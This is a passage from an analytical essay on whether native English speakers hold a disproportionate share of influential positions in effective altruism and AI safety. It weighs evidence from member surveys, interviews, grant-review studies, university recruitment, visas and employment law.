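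Some of the extra influence may be deserved. Guzman writes that teammates saw the fluent members' ideas as better, while Reiche writes that fluent members contributed more and better ideas. Both could be true, but it is hard for a teammate to judge an idea separately from how well someone explains it.

Language may also affect who wins arguments. Hideg and colleagues describe a study in which non-native speakers felt more at risk of being stereotyped in conflicts with native speakers than with other non-native speakers, which led them to give way or avoid the issue. Someone who does that in strategy discussions loses influence even if everyone else is polite and willing to listen.

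Other researchers followed 519 people in 101 newly formed teams in the United Kingdom. They suggested that being a foreigner can make people feel less safe speaking up, and that colleagues then rate them as less competent. This explanation doesn't depend on language, so it could apply to an American in a London team.

### Nodding along at conferences

An Italian member of effective altruism who taught themselves English from the age of 22 wrote on the movement's forum that they felt shy and sometimes stupid while spending about half a year among other members in London. The member does public outreach about rationality and is a fast, confident talker in Italian. Native speakers in London talked very quickly and used a lot of metaphors, technical terms and cultural references. The member often just nodded, fearing that asking "Can you repeat that, please?" would sound slow in a community that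 prizes intelligence and efficiency. More than a couple of times, the other person gave up on the conversation.

Another Italian disagreed in the comments, and was 90% confident that asking for an explanation usually makes people look smarter and more interested. Even proficient English speakers at one conference hadn't known the words "marquee" and "MC". The original poster replied that native speakers would see someone who kept asking as "the dumb foreigner", at least for the first few years. They discussed settling the question with a bet or an anonymous survey of native speakers, though apparently nobody ran the survey. The commenter worried that it would be biased, since people's considered answers might differ from their snap judgements.

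Both may be right, in different situations. One question about an unfamiliar word probably does no harm, but a person who needs every third sentence repeated will find it harder to make a good impression. Either way, people who nod instead of asking may miss the name of a fund that is open for applications, or agree to something they haven't understood.

The commenter also worried that asking native speakers to adapt could make them less willing to meet non-native speakers. One of the commenter's most valuable conversations was with a well-known senior member at a conference, who was visibly tired after a long day of one-on-one meetings. If that person had felt obliged to make a special effort with non-native speakers, they might have given their last free slot to a native speaker. The commenter also finds conferences difficult because English is much harder for them to follow in a crowded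 room than in a quiet one, while they notice hardly any difference in Italian. They say alcohol affects their English about ten times as much as their Italian.

How native speakers talk also makes a big difference. One native English speaker who had lived abroad for most of their adult life reported understanding 95% to 99% of what people said in the local language when those people adapted their speech, but only 20% to 50% of what a random person on the street said. Most people at a conference in London or San Francisco probably know English much better than that person knew the local language, so they would miss less. But a native speaker who has never had to function in another language may not realise how much listeners are missing.

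Non-native speakers can have the same prejudice. The Italian commenter admitted to once relying too much on fluency when judging how well someone would do on a project. They also once greatly underestimated an opportunity because they believed that being a non-native speaker would limit what they could contribute. People who underestimate themselves like this may never apply, and funders and employers won't know they were interested.

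Gogloza, who organised an international conference for activists, took accent-reduction lessons before evaluators assessed Gogloza's employer. The process included a long conversation in English, and Gogloza didn't want a Polish accent to lower the score for colleagues' work. Gogloza has a degree in English, so even people with excellent English can feel this pressure. The story shows that non-native speakers may spend time and money preparing for a bias they can't confirm, but not that the evaluators cared about accent or that the lessons changed their opinion.

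### A second language made of jargon

Newcomers to effective altruism also have to learn the movement's vocabulary. Members say "updating" for changing one's mind in response to evidence, and "outside view" for judging a case by what usually happens in similar ones. An American who had spent about three years at school in France compared this vocabulary to a foreign language. People in France had patronised or ignored the American for speaking halting French. Later, at university, the American noticed that classmates interrupted and dismissed international students more than other students, even when the international students' comments seemed more insightful.

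The American's post was mainly about people without a scientific or mathematical background. When such a person misuses a term, experienced members may conclude that the person lacks knowledge or ability and end the conversation. This can have lasting consequences, because senior members often spot promising students through personal connections or chance conversations and then help them find mentors and jobs.

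It is unclear whether the movement's jargon adds to non-native speakers' disadvantage. Native speakers don't grow up knowing what the movement means by "outside view", and a Brazilian who has read the forum for years may use the term more accurately than a new member from Ohio. Jargon could therefore reduce native speakers' advantage, much as academic English does in Hyland's account. But non-native speakers have to learn the special meanings while also keeping up with the rest of the conversation.

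One commenter defended the movement's way of talking, arguing that its quantitative style of thinking had been essential to its success. If so, how people talk may help identify those who think quantitatively. But it is a poor test if it also rejects people who understand the ideas but use the wrong words.

### What non-Western members said in interviews

In 2024, a member from South-East Asia published interviews with 21 non-Western members about their dealings with Western members. The interviewer contacted 43 people who had attended one conference and had spent most of their lives in non-Western countries. Twenty-one of them agreed to talk, as did three others. Three of the 24 did not approve their accounts for publication.

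Nineteen of the 21 said almost all their interactions in effective altruism had been neutral or positive. But most could think of at least one specific problem when asked.

| Type of problem | People who reported it | Share of 21 | Share of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generally negative interaction | 9 | 43% | 47% |
| A subtle exclusion by Western members | 10 | 48% | 53% |
| A subtle exclusion by non-Western members, including by themselves | 4 | 19% | 21% |
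| Any of these | 17 | 81% | 89% |

The write-up lists these counts as out of 19, but its percentages (43%, 48%, 19% and 81%) are shares of 21. The mistake makes little difference to the overall findings.

Three of the 21 interviewees (14%) said that the English language barrier was hard to overcome, fewer than the four who mentioned difficulty connecting with Western members or the four who described demeaning treatment. With so few interviews, the margin of error would run from about 3% to 36% even if the interviewees had been a random sample.

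One interviewee described an event where Western members visibly ignored a speaker who was making good points, then paid more attention to someone else who paraphrased those points. The interviewee thought the speaker's language or social skills might have been the reason, and considered accent the least charitable explanation. If language was the reason, this is an unusually clear example of someone losing credit for an idea, because the audience heard the same points twice.

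Other accounts were about the effort of fitting in. One interviewee spoke better English with Westerners, but doing so took more mental energy. Another felt pressure to use AI tools to make their English sound more sophisticated. A third noticed friends changing their accents or writing style to seem more Western, and using the movement's jargon in ways that didn't feel genuine. In one discussion, native speakers agreed to speak louder and slower for a non-native speaker, but eventually went back to their old habits. But one interviewee remembered two Westerners who realised they were dominating a discussion and spoke less so that the interviewee could take part.

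Of the 14 interviewees who compared interactions in effective altruism with those elsewhere, 7 found them about the same, 5 found them better in effective altruism and 2 found them worse. That makes it less likely that the movement is especially unwelcoming, but it doesn't rule out a disadvantage that non-native speakers face everywhere.

The interviews probably missed the people with the worst experiences. People whose English made conferences miserable would be less likely to attend one, or to agree to a half-hour conversation about it. Eight of the interviewees lived in Northern Europe by the time they were interviewed, and the interviewer used the United Nations classification, which counts the United Kingdom as part of that region. The interviewer didn't ask about first languages, so some interviewees may have been native English speakers. The study also excluded Italians, Germans and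 other Europeans.

Participants in a discussion group at a retreat in the Philippines made similar complaints. Three supported the idea that members from cultures with lower perceived status have to work harder to be included, and one had heard from someone who needed two or three times as much effort to join events and book meetings. Another participant said that, among people who speak English as a second language, non-Westerners apologise more often than Westerners when using it. The organiser, who was also the interviewer, had suggested some of the topics, including the one about working harder, by sharing personal experiences first. The discussion is therefore better evidence that these things happen than of how often they happen.

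Larger surveys found only small differences. At the movement's main conferences in 2023, non-Western attendees rated how welcome they felt at 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.54 for Western attendees. From all this evidence, the interviewer concluded that bad interactions were a common but minor problem for most non-Western members, and did not think organisations should make it a high priority. That conclusion seems fair for how members feel, but it leaves open whether they get the same opportunities, such as coming to a grantmaker's attention.

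One commenter pointed out that Western members probably have awkward or dismissive conversations all the time too. To find out whether non-Western members have more of them, someone would need to ask both groups the same questions.

### The Swiss project

Pham's main example about funding comes from Switzerland. Someone told Pham that a Swiss project was hard to assess because the assessors didn't know how selective it was, while they had a much better sense of this for US projects. Pham feared that funders might pass over promising projects for this reason.

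Selectivity matters to a funder because, if a programme accepts one in twenty strong applicants, the people who get in are probably good. But a grantmaker in San Francisco may not know whether the applicants to a programme in Zurich were strong.

This problem has more to do with local knowledge than with language. An American running the same project in Zurich would also have faced it, and a Swiss person might have avoided it by running a project in Boston. Language could have contributed if the grantmaker could not read German sources or talk easily to people who knew the project. Even so, the example is better evidence that funders prefer familiar places than that they prefer native English speakers.

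One of the 21 interviewees described a call in which an effective altruism grantmaker was supposed to explain why an application had failed. The grantmaker seemed callous and uninterested, and ended the call much earlier than expected. The applicant suspected that cultural differences had played a part but wasn't sure. The grantmaker may have been tired, or bad at giving feedback to anyone.

A participant in the discussion group noticed that some non-Westerners write long emails when asking for funding, while some Westerners write short ones. Gogloza suggests this may be because people who can't find the exact word in English often have to describe what they mean. A busy grantmaker might take a long email as a sign of muddled thinking.

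### What aid agencies pay for

Foreign aid has had similar problems for longer, and researchers have studied them more. In *Linguistic Capital and Inequality in Aid Relations*, Roth (2019) treats language skills as a form of capital that brings status to those who have them. Roth argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how the dominance of English in international aid organisations contributes to inequality.

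Funders can reinforce that dominance through what they ask applicants to write. For *Language, NGOs and Inclusion*, Crack interviewed nine senior officials at the Department for International Development, which then managed about three-quarters of Britain's £13.4 billion aid budget. The department set its grant conditions on the assumption that applicants had fluent English. According to Crack, this typically meant that only large organisations based in rich countries had the skills to win funds, while local groups that knew the communities better were at a disadvantage.

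One official thought the preference was unconscious and said "you're automatically drawn towards" people who speak your language. The official added that organisations such as Oxfam end up speaking for communities that may not want them to. Pham similarly describes grantmakers who back what is familiar and clearly explained. But the official was giving only a personal view. Large charities also have accountants, experienced bid writers and long track records, so a small group in Malawi with perfect English would still struggle to compete with Oxfam.

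The department required good English from applicants, but officials were much less demanding about other languages. They generally assumed that the charities they funded could communicate with local people, and rarely asked about translators or interpreters.

Good English can also hide poor information. Another official, who was heavily involved in research, told Crack that local market-research firms often collected the data without proper training. By the time someone had turned the answers into a well-written English report, the report could be very different from what people had said. A funder who judges a project by its reports may not notice the difference.

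Footitt, Crack and Tesseur studied the same subject from the charities' side, working with British-based organisations and with development workers in Kyrgyzstan, Malawi and Peru. In Malawi, workers described donors who planned projects around English buzzwords that are hard to translate into local languages. Organisations had to adopt the donors' vocabulary to get money and write their reports. Interviews with 14 staff at Europe's largest network of environmental charities suggested that the prestige of English may also lead people to overlook colleagues' skills in other languages.

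These studies rely on interviews, so they can explain how English might affect funding but can't measure the size of the effect. Donors do have a large preference for familiar organisations. Devex's *New report reveals limited funding for global south organizations* describes an analysis of a dozen aid donors from 2009 to 2021. They gave almost 63% of their civil society funding to organisations in the donor's own country and a little over 8% to organisations in the global south. Language may explain part of that difference, but so may politics, accounting rules and personal contacts.

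Local effective altruism groups usually have no professional bid writers, so when they have to apply for money, the quality of the application may depend on one organiser's English.

### Does the language of a proposal change its chances?

The largest study of language and grants comes from Canada, where researchers can apply for public money in English or French. *English or Perish?* (Larregue and Pavie, 2026) analysed 56,680 applications to the country's main funder of social sciences and humanities, and drew on interviews with 45 people who had served on its review committees. Applications in English were slightly more likely to succeed. Most of this advantage reflected the greater recognition given to applicants who had published in prestigious English-language journals. The value of English varied greatly between disciplines.

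Reviewers may therefore have cared less about the language of the proposal than about the reputation the applicant had already built in English. This fits the earlier evidence that non-native speakers publish less in English. But the comparison is between applications in different languages, not between native and non-native speakers. A French speaker from Montreal could apply in French, whereas a French speaker who wants money from Coefficient Giving will almost certainly write in English.

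*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019), a study of gender, provides an experiment-like test of wording. It covers 6,794 proposals on infectious diseases that US-based researchers sent to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers didn't know who had written them. Each reviewer read about a hundred proposals per round and could give one a gold rating and up to five others a silver rating. About 9% of the proposals won grants of $100,000 each.

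Although the reviewers couldn't see names, women's proposals were about 20% less likely to receive a gold rating and 15% less likely to receive a silver one. Differences in topic and publication record did not explain the gap.

Word choice statistically accounted for more than half of the gender gap in reviewers' scores, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Kolev and colleagues took the 500 most frequent words and measured how evenly each one appeared across ten subject areas. They called the more evenly spread half "broad" and the other half "narrow". "Prevent" would presumably be broad and "mosquito" narrow. Women used more narrow words and fewer broad ones, and reviewers gave lower scores to proposals with narrow words.

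Applicants who used the broad words that reviewers liked did not go on to produce better research, and on some measures they did slightly worse. However, reviewers may have been responding to more than wording, since a proposal full of narrow words may describe a more limited project.

Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for native and non-native speakers, so the study can only serve as an analogy. The comparison could go either way. Non-native speakers might use more narrow words, because technical vocabulary is the English they know best from work, or more broad words, because they know fewer alternatives. But the study shows that a group can do worse in a blinded review because of how its members write.

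The effect also depends on the funder. A later paper, *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2022), compared applications from a common pool of researchers to the Gates Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Men and women wrote differently in both sets of applications, but the effect of those differences on who got funded varied greatly between the two funders.

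The National Institutes of Health sends proposals to specialists, who know the applicants' names and discuss the proposals as a group. At the Gates Foundation, reviewers came from many fields and scored proposals independently, and one enthusiastic reviewer could greatly improve a proposal's chances. A grantmaker in effective altruism who covers many subjects and decides mostly alone probably works more like a Gates reviewer, except that the grantmaker usually knows who is applying. They may have to rely heavily on how convincing a proposal sounds, particularly in a field where they can't easily check the technical details.

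## Could country, university or early arrival explain the pattern instead?

Effective altruism might still have mostly native English speakers in influential positions even if nobody held an applicant's English against them. The movement started in Oxford and the United States, its organisations recruit from British and American universities, and many of the influential jobs are in London, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. People who grew up nearby have an advantage at each point, and most of them also grew up speaking English. But good English also helps people get into those universities and move to those cities, so these explanations overlap with Pham's.

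### Did native speakers simply get there first?

One commenter on Pham's post attributed the pattern partly to a founder effect, in which a group keeps resembling the people who started it. The commenter said that the people who have been in the movement longest tend to hold the top jobs.

The surveys suggest that most early members lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* grouped respondents by the year they got involved. Between 85% and 91% of those who joined earliest lived in these two countries, compared with half or fewer of those who joined from 2017 onwards. In 2024 the survey team again found that members in both countries, especially the United Kingdom, had been involved for a long time relative to their age.

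How much early arrival explains depends on how many leaders joined early, which the organisers of the leaders' meeting didn't publish. If native speakers made up 88% of early members and 50% of later ones, judging by where they live, about two-thirds of the people at the 2023 meeting would have to be early members to produce Michel's 76%. That is plausible for a gathering of senior people.

But some early members who live in Britain or the United States grew up elsewhere. If 81% of the early members in those two countries come from the country they live in, as in the 2024 survey, native speakers make up only about 71% of the earliest joiners, plus a few people in places such as Australia. Even a meeting of only early members might then have had slightly fewer native speakers than Michel counted.

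The figures for the early years are also uncertain, because few survey respondents joined that early and a handful of them can change the percentages a lot. In the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the two countries' combined share of the movement fell only from 60% in 2009 to 53% in 2018. If the 60% figure is closer to the truth, early arrival explains very little.

Both surveys reached only people who had stayed. If early members from other countries had been more likely to leave, the first groups would now look more British and American than they were. Rethink Priorities checked for this by comparing people who joined in the same year across the surveys from 2015 to 2020, and the share living in Britain and the US stayed about the same. That also counts slightly against the idea that language drives people out of the movement, though members could stay for years without getting an influential job.

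A founder effect should fade as newer members become senior, and some people who joined in 2017 have now been involved for nine years. If someone repeated Michel's count and found that the share of native speakers had not fallen, early arrival would be a less convincing explanation.

Language may also have affected who joined early. The survey team suggested that English-speaking countries were natural early audiences because most of the movement's material was in English. In 2011, a student in Madrid with weak English would have had little to read about the movement, even if the ideas appealed to them.

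### Are members in English-speaking countries more committed?

Organisations presumably choose leaders from their most committed members. If those members mostly lived in English-speaking countries, the whole membership would be the wrong group to compare leaders with. The 2024 survey asked people how engaged they were, so it can be used to estimate where the highly engaged ones live.

| Where respondents live | Share of all respondents | Highly engaged | Share of all highly engaged respondents |
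|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 24% | 29.8% |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 41% | 19.9% |
| Canada and Australia | 8.7% | 25% | 7.8% |
| Other European countries | 32% | 28% | 32.3% |
| Elsewhere | 11.3% | 25% | 10.2% |

The last column is each region's share of respondents multiplied by its rate of high engagement, then divided by the total. The survey team didn't publish separate rates for Canada and Australia, so the table uses the average for countries outside Europe and the United States for both.

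The four English-speaking countries have 56.6% of all respondents and about 57.5% of the highly engaged ones. British members are unusually engaged, but American members are slightly less engaged than average and more than twice as numerous, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Engagement therefore explains almost none of the gap between members and leaders.

Engagement varies much more between cities. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the top category, compared with 51% in Washington and 49% in London. Members in Toronto and Seattle were less engaged, although both cities are in English-speaking countries. The *EA Survey 2020* analysis of engagement also found, using statistical models, that living in one of the movement's major cities was associated with higher engagement.

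Some of the causation probably runs in the other direction. A person who gets a job at an effective altruism organisation in Oxford becomes highly engaged almost by definition, and may have moved there for the job. Rethink Priorities noted that people outside the main centres may find it harder to work for an organisation or attend a conference. Low engagement in Warsaw or Manila could therefore be a result of having fewer opportunities as well as a cause.

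### Recruiting from top universities

Another commenter under Pham's post thought hiring habits were part of the explanation, because English-speaking universities dominate the world rankings and effective altruism organisations tend to hire recent graduates of top-ranked universities.

Someone replied that this habit may itself favour English speakers. In most other countries, the best students are spread across many universities rather than concentrated at a few famous ones, so a recruiter has to find them through their grades or honours programmes. An employer in London who knows how hard it is to get into Harvard may not know which Dutch honours programme is equally selective. The first commenter answered that many of the best foreign students go to the top English-speaking universities, but the second doubted that those universities were big enough for this to matter much.

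Members are more likely than most graduates to have attended a highly ranked university. In the 2024 survey, almost 30% of those who named a university had been to one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% to one of the top 200. Highly ranked universities outside English-speaking countries had somewhat fewer members than their rank would suggest.

People whom funders notice are more likely than other members to have attended a top-ranked university. In 2020 the movement's largest funder surveyed 217 people whose careers it thought likely to be especially valuable for humanity's long-term future. About 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the 15 top-ranked universities, compared with 15% of members in general. The funder had to know about people to invite them, so the difference may reflect who comes to a funder's attention as much as who does the best work.

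Support for student groups could reinforce the pattern. In 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began a pilot that gives extra help to groups at ten "top universities". Eight are in the United States, and the others are Oxford and Cambridge. CEA wants each group to produce at least eight highly engaged people a year who take significant action. CEA's regular programme is far more international and supported 189 organisers from 34 countries in 2024. An earlier list of 16 favoured universities included only one outside the United States and Britain, the University of Hong Kong.

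A forum member had warned that this sort of list sets a higher bar for some nationalities. Getting into a leading university abroad is harder than getting into one at home, so a German needs to be more exceptional than a Briton to get into Oxford and benefit from the spending there. Others pointed out that Germany has hardly any universities that prestigious, which makes its strongest students harder to find. That's a fair practical reason to start with Oxford, but the opportunity is still unequal.

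The forum post *On Elitism in EA* argues that experience at an elite institution is fairly good evidence of ability. A commenter who had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants at a research organisation reported seeing no link between attending a famous university and doing well on work tests or in the job, but hadn't run an analysis. Of the organisation's 41 research and executive staff, 13 had been to a top-25 university. They were 5 of the 12 managers (42%) and 8 of the other 29 staff (28%). If two fewer managers had been to one, the difference would have reversed, so these figures can't show whether a famous university helps people get promoted there.

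The university explanation is plausible, since funders and group organisers clearly focus on a small number of universities. How much of the pattern it explains is unknown, because not all Oxford or Stanford graduates are native speakers and none of these surveys recorded first language.

### Jobs in three cities, and permission to take them

Country of residence alone could explain Michel's count, since members living in the United States and the United Kingdom appear at least as likely to be native speakers as the people at the meeting were. But most members live outside the big centres, with only about 16% of survey respondents in London (6.7%), the Bay Area (5.7%) and Washington (3.8%). A person elsewhere who wants an influential job will often have to move or persuade an employer to let them work remotely.

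The organisations had reasons unrelated to language for choosing these cities. GiveWell, which recommends charities, started in New York, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, apparently started in Georgia. According to one forum member, both moved to the Bay Area to be closer to their funders. Another pointed out that AI safety groups would want to be there anyway, because so many AI companies are based there.

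Some jobs are easier to take with the right passport. An American can accept a job in Washington without a visa, but a Norwegian needs one and probably an employer willing to sponsor it. Chang's *Doing Good Better is a Privilege* quotes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describing its top career options as "focused on people who can work in English-speaking countries". Visa rules can also hold back native English speakers. An Australian also needs a visa to work in Washington, while a native French speaker with American parents may not.

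Citizenship matters most in policy work, because governments can reserve posts for their own citizens or require security checks that are hard for recent arrivals to pass. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed AI safety vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Public institutions posted 386 of them, mostly in the United States and Britain, including 215 at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government. Policy was among the main skills for 34% of the 349 leadership vacancies. Many jobs never appear on the board, and Zurek suspects this is especially true of senior ones.

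Some immigration rules involve language directly. Britain generally requires skilled workers from abroad to prove that they speak English, but exempts citizens of countries such as Australia and the United States, where most people speak it. Someone applying from Brazil therefore usually has to complete an extra step before starting work.

### How controlling for university can hide language

A researcher could compare only people with the same university, city and length of membership. If native speakers still did better, that would suggest language is important, but language could still matter a great deal even if they didn't.

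Country of birth is a confounder, meaning it affects both the supposed cause (being a native English speaker) and the outcome (getting an influential position). Someone born in Manchester is likely to speak English as a child, but most people born there also have a British passport and live a train ride from London. If one of them becomes a grantmaker, the passport and the proximity to London may be the reason. A fair test of the effect of language therefore has to control for birthplace.

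Language can affect which university a person attends. A native English speaker can read the prospectus, write the application and sit the interview in their first language. University is then partly a mediator, a route through which language affects access to influential positions. Controlling for university also removes the part of the language effect that passes through it.

In this invented example, top universities admit 40% of native speakers but 20% of equally able non-native speakers. Half of that difference comes from English and half from fees and distance. Later, 20% of graduates from top universities reach influential jobs, compared with 5% of other people, whatever their first language.

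| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Non-native speakers if English were no obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get into a top university | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Reach influential jobs from a top university | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Reach influential jobs by another path | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Total in influential jobs | 110 | 80 | 95 |

In the example, native speakers get 30 more of the jobs than non-native speakers, 15 of them because of English. But a researcher who compared only graduates of top universities would find that 20% of each group succeeded, and would find no difference among the other applicants either. No employer here treats anyone unfairly because of language, so changing how employers interview would not help the people who lost out, though helping students with their university applications might.

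The same reasoning applies to early arrival and to place. A person born in an English-speaking country is more likely to grow up with English and to have the right to work near the main organisations. English makes it easier to read the early books and blogs, get into a well-known university, and feel at home in London or Washington. People who do these things meet senior members and hear about jobs, and their English may help them again at the interview. Country of birth affects both childhood language and these later steps, but childhood language can affect the later steps too.

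Pham and the commenters who blamed founding or universities may therefore agree more than they seem to, because their explanations could all be true of the same person. For example, a British student might find the movement in 2012 because its books are in English, join the group at Oxford, and get a job in London through a friend from that group.

### Comparisons that would separate language from place

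A useful study would follow native and non-native English speakers who graduated from the same university as they applied for the same post. All of them would already have the right to work in the country, so visas couldn't affect the result. Any remaining gap between the two groups might be due to language, although family contacts and familiarity with local culture could also contribute.

If 10% of native speakers and 4% of non-native speakers passed the interview stage, as in the earlier example of accent bias, such a study would need about 280 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single vacancy attracts that many graduates of one university, but several employers could pool their records.

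An equal pass rate for native and non-native Oxford graduates wouldn't prove that the interviews were fair. If the forum member was right that foreigners face a higher bar for admission to Oxford, the non-native graduates would be stronger on average and should pass more often. Anonymous work tests would help researchers check for bias by letting them compare graduates with similar scores.

Published data from effective altruism and AI safety can't show whether country, university or early arrival explains the pattern, because they leave out first language. Peters and colleagues came closer to testing this among philosophers, but they had no data on the prestige of people's universities. Experiments with recorded accents can show that an accent penalty exists, but not how much of the imbalance among leaders it explains.

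*English language and the career progression of academics in Anglophone universities* draws on interviews with senior managers and academics who spoke English as an additional language at three universities in Dublin. The academics described language-related difficulties even though they already had jobs there, so living outside an English-speaking country can't be the whole explanation. But the effects of language were hard to separate from other academic factors, and the researchers warn against ranking people's privilege by first language alone. Interviews also can't show whether a native speaker with the same record would have risen faster.

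Comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians would remove most differences in citizenship, since both groups need the same permission to work in Washington or London. But only about 100 people in the 2024 survey lived in Canada, and far fewer Canadians are likely to be leaders.

Australians and New Zealanders may offer the easiest test. Most are native English speakers, but they live a long way from the main organisations and usually need visas to work there. If they reach influential positions about as often as Germans and Dutch people who joined at the same time, place probably matters more than language. If they reach them nearly as often as Americans do, language becomes a more likely explanation. Anyone with a list of leaders and the years they joined could make a rough start by asking where each leader grew up.

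## Is fluent English a fair requirement for these jobs?

Sarah Levin replied to Pham that even if a careful study found that native speakers win influential jobs because of their English, that might be fair, because the jobs might need good English.

### Levin's case

Levin was sure that the situation frustrated non-native speakers, but thought that these jobs depend heavily on communicating in English, especially those that shape the movement's thinking. People who have practised a skill since childhood will usually be better at it, so organisations that hire the best candidates will hire more of them. Levin compared this to basketball, where the underrepresentation of short people is unfair in a cosmic sense but doesn't mean there is a problem with the sport.

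Levin could have added that these organisations exist to help other people, not to share out good jobs. If a charity that provides malaria nets passes over the most persuasive candidate for director and raises less money as a result, fewer families get nets.

Levin therefore wanted personal remedies, not structural ones. Levin thought native speakers should make some effort to learn what working in a second language is like, as part of communicating well in English. Non-native speakers, in Levin's view, should work on their fluency, as most of those seeking such positions already do. Pham agreed that the situation made sense and that personal efforts were necessary, but thought changing how the movement is organised could also help.

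The basketball comparison has a weakness. Coaches pick players for how well they score and defend, not for their height, although many good players are tall. Coaches also find out within weeks whether a new player is any good, whereas a funder may wait years to learn whether a grantmaker chose well. A funder that hires whoever sounds best at interview is more like a coach who picks a team by height alone.

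Communicating well in English is also different from sounding like a native speaker. A Briton who talks fast and jokes about British television will be hard for a room of Poles and Brazilians to follow. *Linguistic justice in academic philosophy* (Finocchiaro and Perrine, 2023) argues that idiomatic writing can be more vivid but is often harder to follow for readers who lack the cultural background, so a journal with an international audience may make its papers less clear by insisting on it. Effective altruism has an international audience too, and native speakers may need as much practice as anyone at writing plainly for it.

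### Are other professions more mixed?

One commenter replied to Levin that English probably matters about as much to academics and start-up founders, who seem to have more varied native languages. This was a guess, and the data on academia only partly support it. In 2013 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi found that between 3% and 11% of full-time philosophy staff at three prestigious American universities appeared to be non-native speakers, compared with between 33% and 42% in biology and biochemistry at the same universities. Workplaces that require English can therefore still employ many non-native speakers. But those philosophy departments had a smaller share of them than the funding teams Michel counted, where 30% of the staff seemed to be non-native speakers.

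Journals show a similar contrast. *Stylistic appearances and linguistic diversity* (Contesi, 2023) cites a count of authors in 18 well-ranked journals of analytic philosophy, the tradition that prizes clear, rigorous argument and dominates English-speaking universities. Native English speakers made up about 69% of all authors but only 42% of those in the four logic journals, where more of the argument is written in symbols. A journal's location also seems to matter. In the two logic journals based in English-speaking countries, 62% and 44% of authors were native speakers, compared with 38% and 24% in the two based in the Netherlands.

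Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of start-up founders. Figures on immigrant founders wouldn't settle the question, because they include native English speakers from countries such as Canada.

The commenter's reply therefore works better for laboratory science than for philosophy, which is closer to much of the work in effective altruism. The counts could mean that philosophers need fluent English more than biologists do, as Levin could argue, or that philosophers reward fluency more than they should, as a critic could answer.

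Another commenter wanted the movement's leading thinkers to be very good at logic, statistics and some branch of science or philosophy, but didn't mind if they wrote only in their own language, as long as their work was easy to translate. That might work for a book, but a translator is less help in an interview or over lunch at a conference. Several commenters also expected AI tools to make polished English less valuable.

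### How to tell a real requirement from bias

Levin and Pham could both accept a test based on job performance. Under this test, a language requirement is justified to the extent that it predicts how well people do the job, and any part of a gap in ratings that performance does not explain counts as bias.

Suppose interviewers give native speakers an average of 70 points out of 100 and non-native speakers 62. The organisation then gives every candidate a month's paid trial, marked on the same scale by reviewers who don't know the candidates' native languages. If native speakers average 68 in the trial and non-native speakers 65, three of the eight points in the interview gap reflect a real difference in performance and the other five are bias. Levin would be right about this job if the trial gap were also eight points. If there were no trial gap, all eight points would be bias.

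Nobody seems to have compared interview ratings with later job performance for native and non-native speakers in effective altruism or AI safety. The experiment by Taveras and colleagues made a similar comparison, between employers' guesses and real test scores, but a short test is a poor measure of how well someone does a job.

Job performance is hard to measure fairly. If the manager who found a candidate's accent tiring at interview also writes the annual review, the same bias lowers both scores and makes the interview score look accurate. Organisations also rarely see how the people they rejected would have performed. Non-native speakers who got the job despite a five-point penalty may be unusually good, so comparing them with their native colleagues could hide the bias. If they regularly did better than native colleagues with the same interview scores, that would suggest interviewers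 had underrated them.

Employment law in several places contains a rough version of the test. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Commerce allows managers to base a decision on accent only if the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to do the job. The law firm Winston & Strawn gives two examples from other American guidance. An accent could be a legitimate concern in an airport job that requires short, effective conversations with angry passengers. But an experienced shop worker who is easy to understand may have a discrimination claim if a manager tells them to "try to speak more like an American".

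An Austrian court accepted that a graphic designer needed a certain level of German, but held that asking for German as a "mother tongue" was indirect ethnic discrimination, according to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*. Similarly, an EU court ruled that the EU's own institutions may treat people differently because of language in recruitment only where this meets the actual needs of the service and is proportionate to them, DW reported.

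### Good enough, or as polished as possible?

In *Linguistic Justice and Neoliberalism in Academia* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Miroslav Imbrišević gives Levin some support. He argues that the English a person needs depends on the role, so a philosopher needs more than a traffic warden, and nobody wants a doctor who can't fully understand what patients say. Imbrišević learned Spanish for three years at school and sees no injustice in being unable to get a job teaching philosophy in Spain.

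This is a good defence of requiring a minimum level of English, but it doesn't justify choosing the more eloquent of two candidates who are both well above it, unless the extra eloquence makes that candidate better at the job. Imbrišević doubts that young philosophers need to write with flair, which most native speakers can't do either.

Where the minimum lies, and how much polish is worth beyond it, varies between influential jobs.

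An interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, needs enough English to read papers quickly, explain an experiment and notice when a colleague has misunderstood it. Someone who leads a team needs more, to give feedback and settle disagreements. Beyond that point, better English probably adds little. It won't fix a badly designed experiment, and a colleague can correct the grammar in a paper. Feld and colleagues found that clearer writing makes reviewers somewhat more favourable, but a team can pay an editor to provide that clarity.

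Grantmakers need a higher minimum level of English. They have to spot vague sentences in a budget, ask difficult follow-up questions and tell whether an applicant has avoided answering. They also write memos to persuade colleagues to spend money. But someone can understand English very well without speaking it elegantly. A grantmaker with a strong Polish accent may notice weaknesses in a proposal that a charming native speaker misses.

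Grantmaking is also where bias would be hardest to detect, because hardly anyone follows up the projects that funders reject. Contesi describes a similar problem at philosophy journals. The most prestigious often accept about 5% of submissions, and one of them about 1%. Editors and referees have little time or reason to read each paper carefully, so they rely on whether it looks like good philosophy. Contesi argues that they have increasingly rewarded the appearance of clarity and rigour over actual clarity and rigour. This is an interpretation of the field's history rather than a measurement, and clearly written papers are often clearly argued too. But overworked grantmakers face the same temptation to assume that a well-written proposal is sound.

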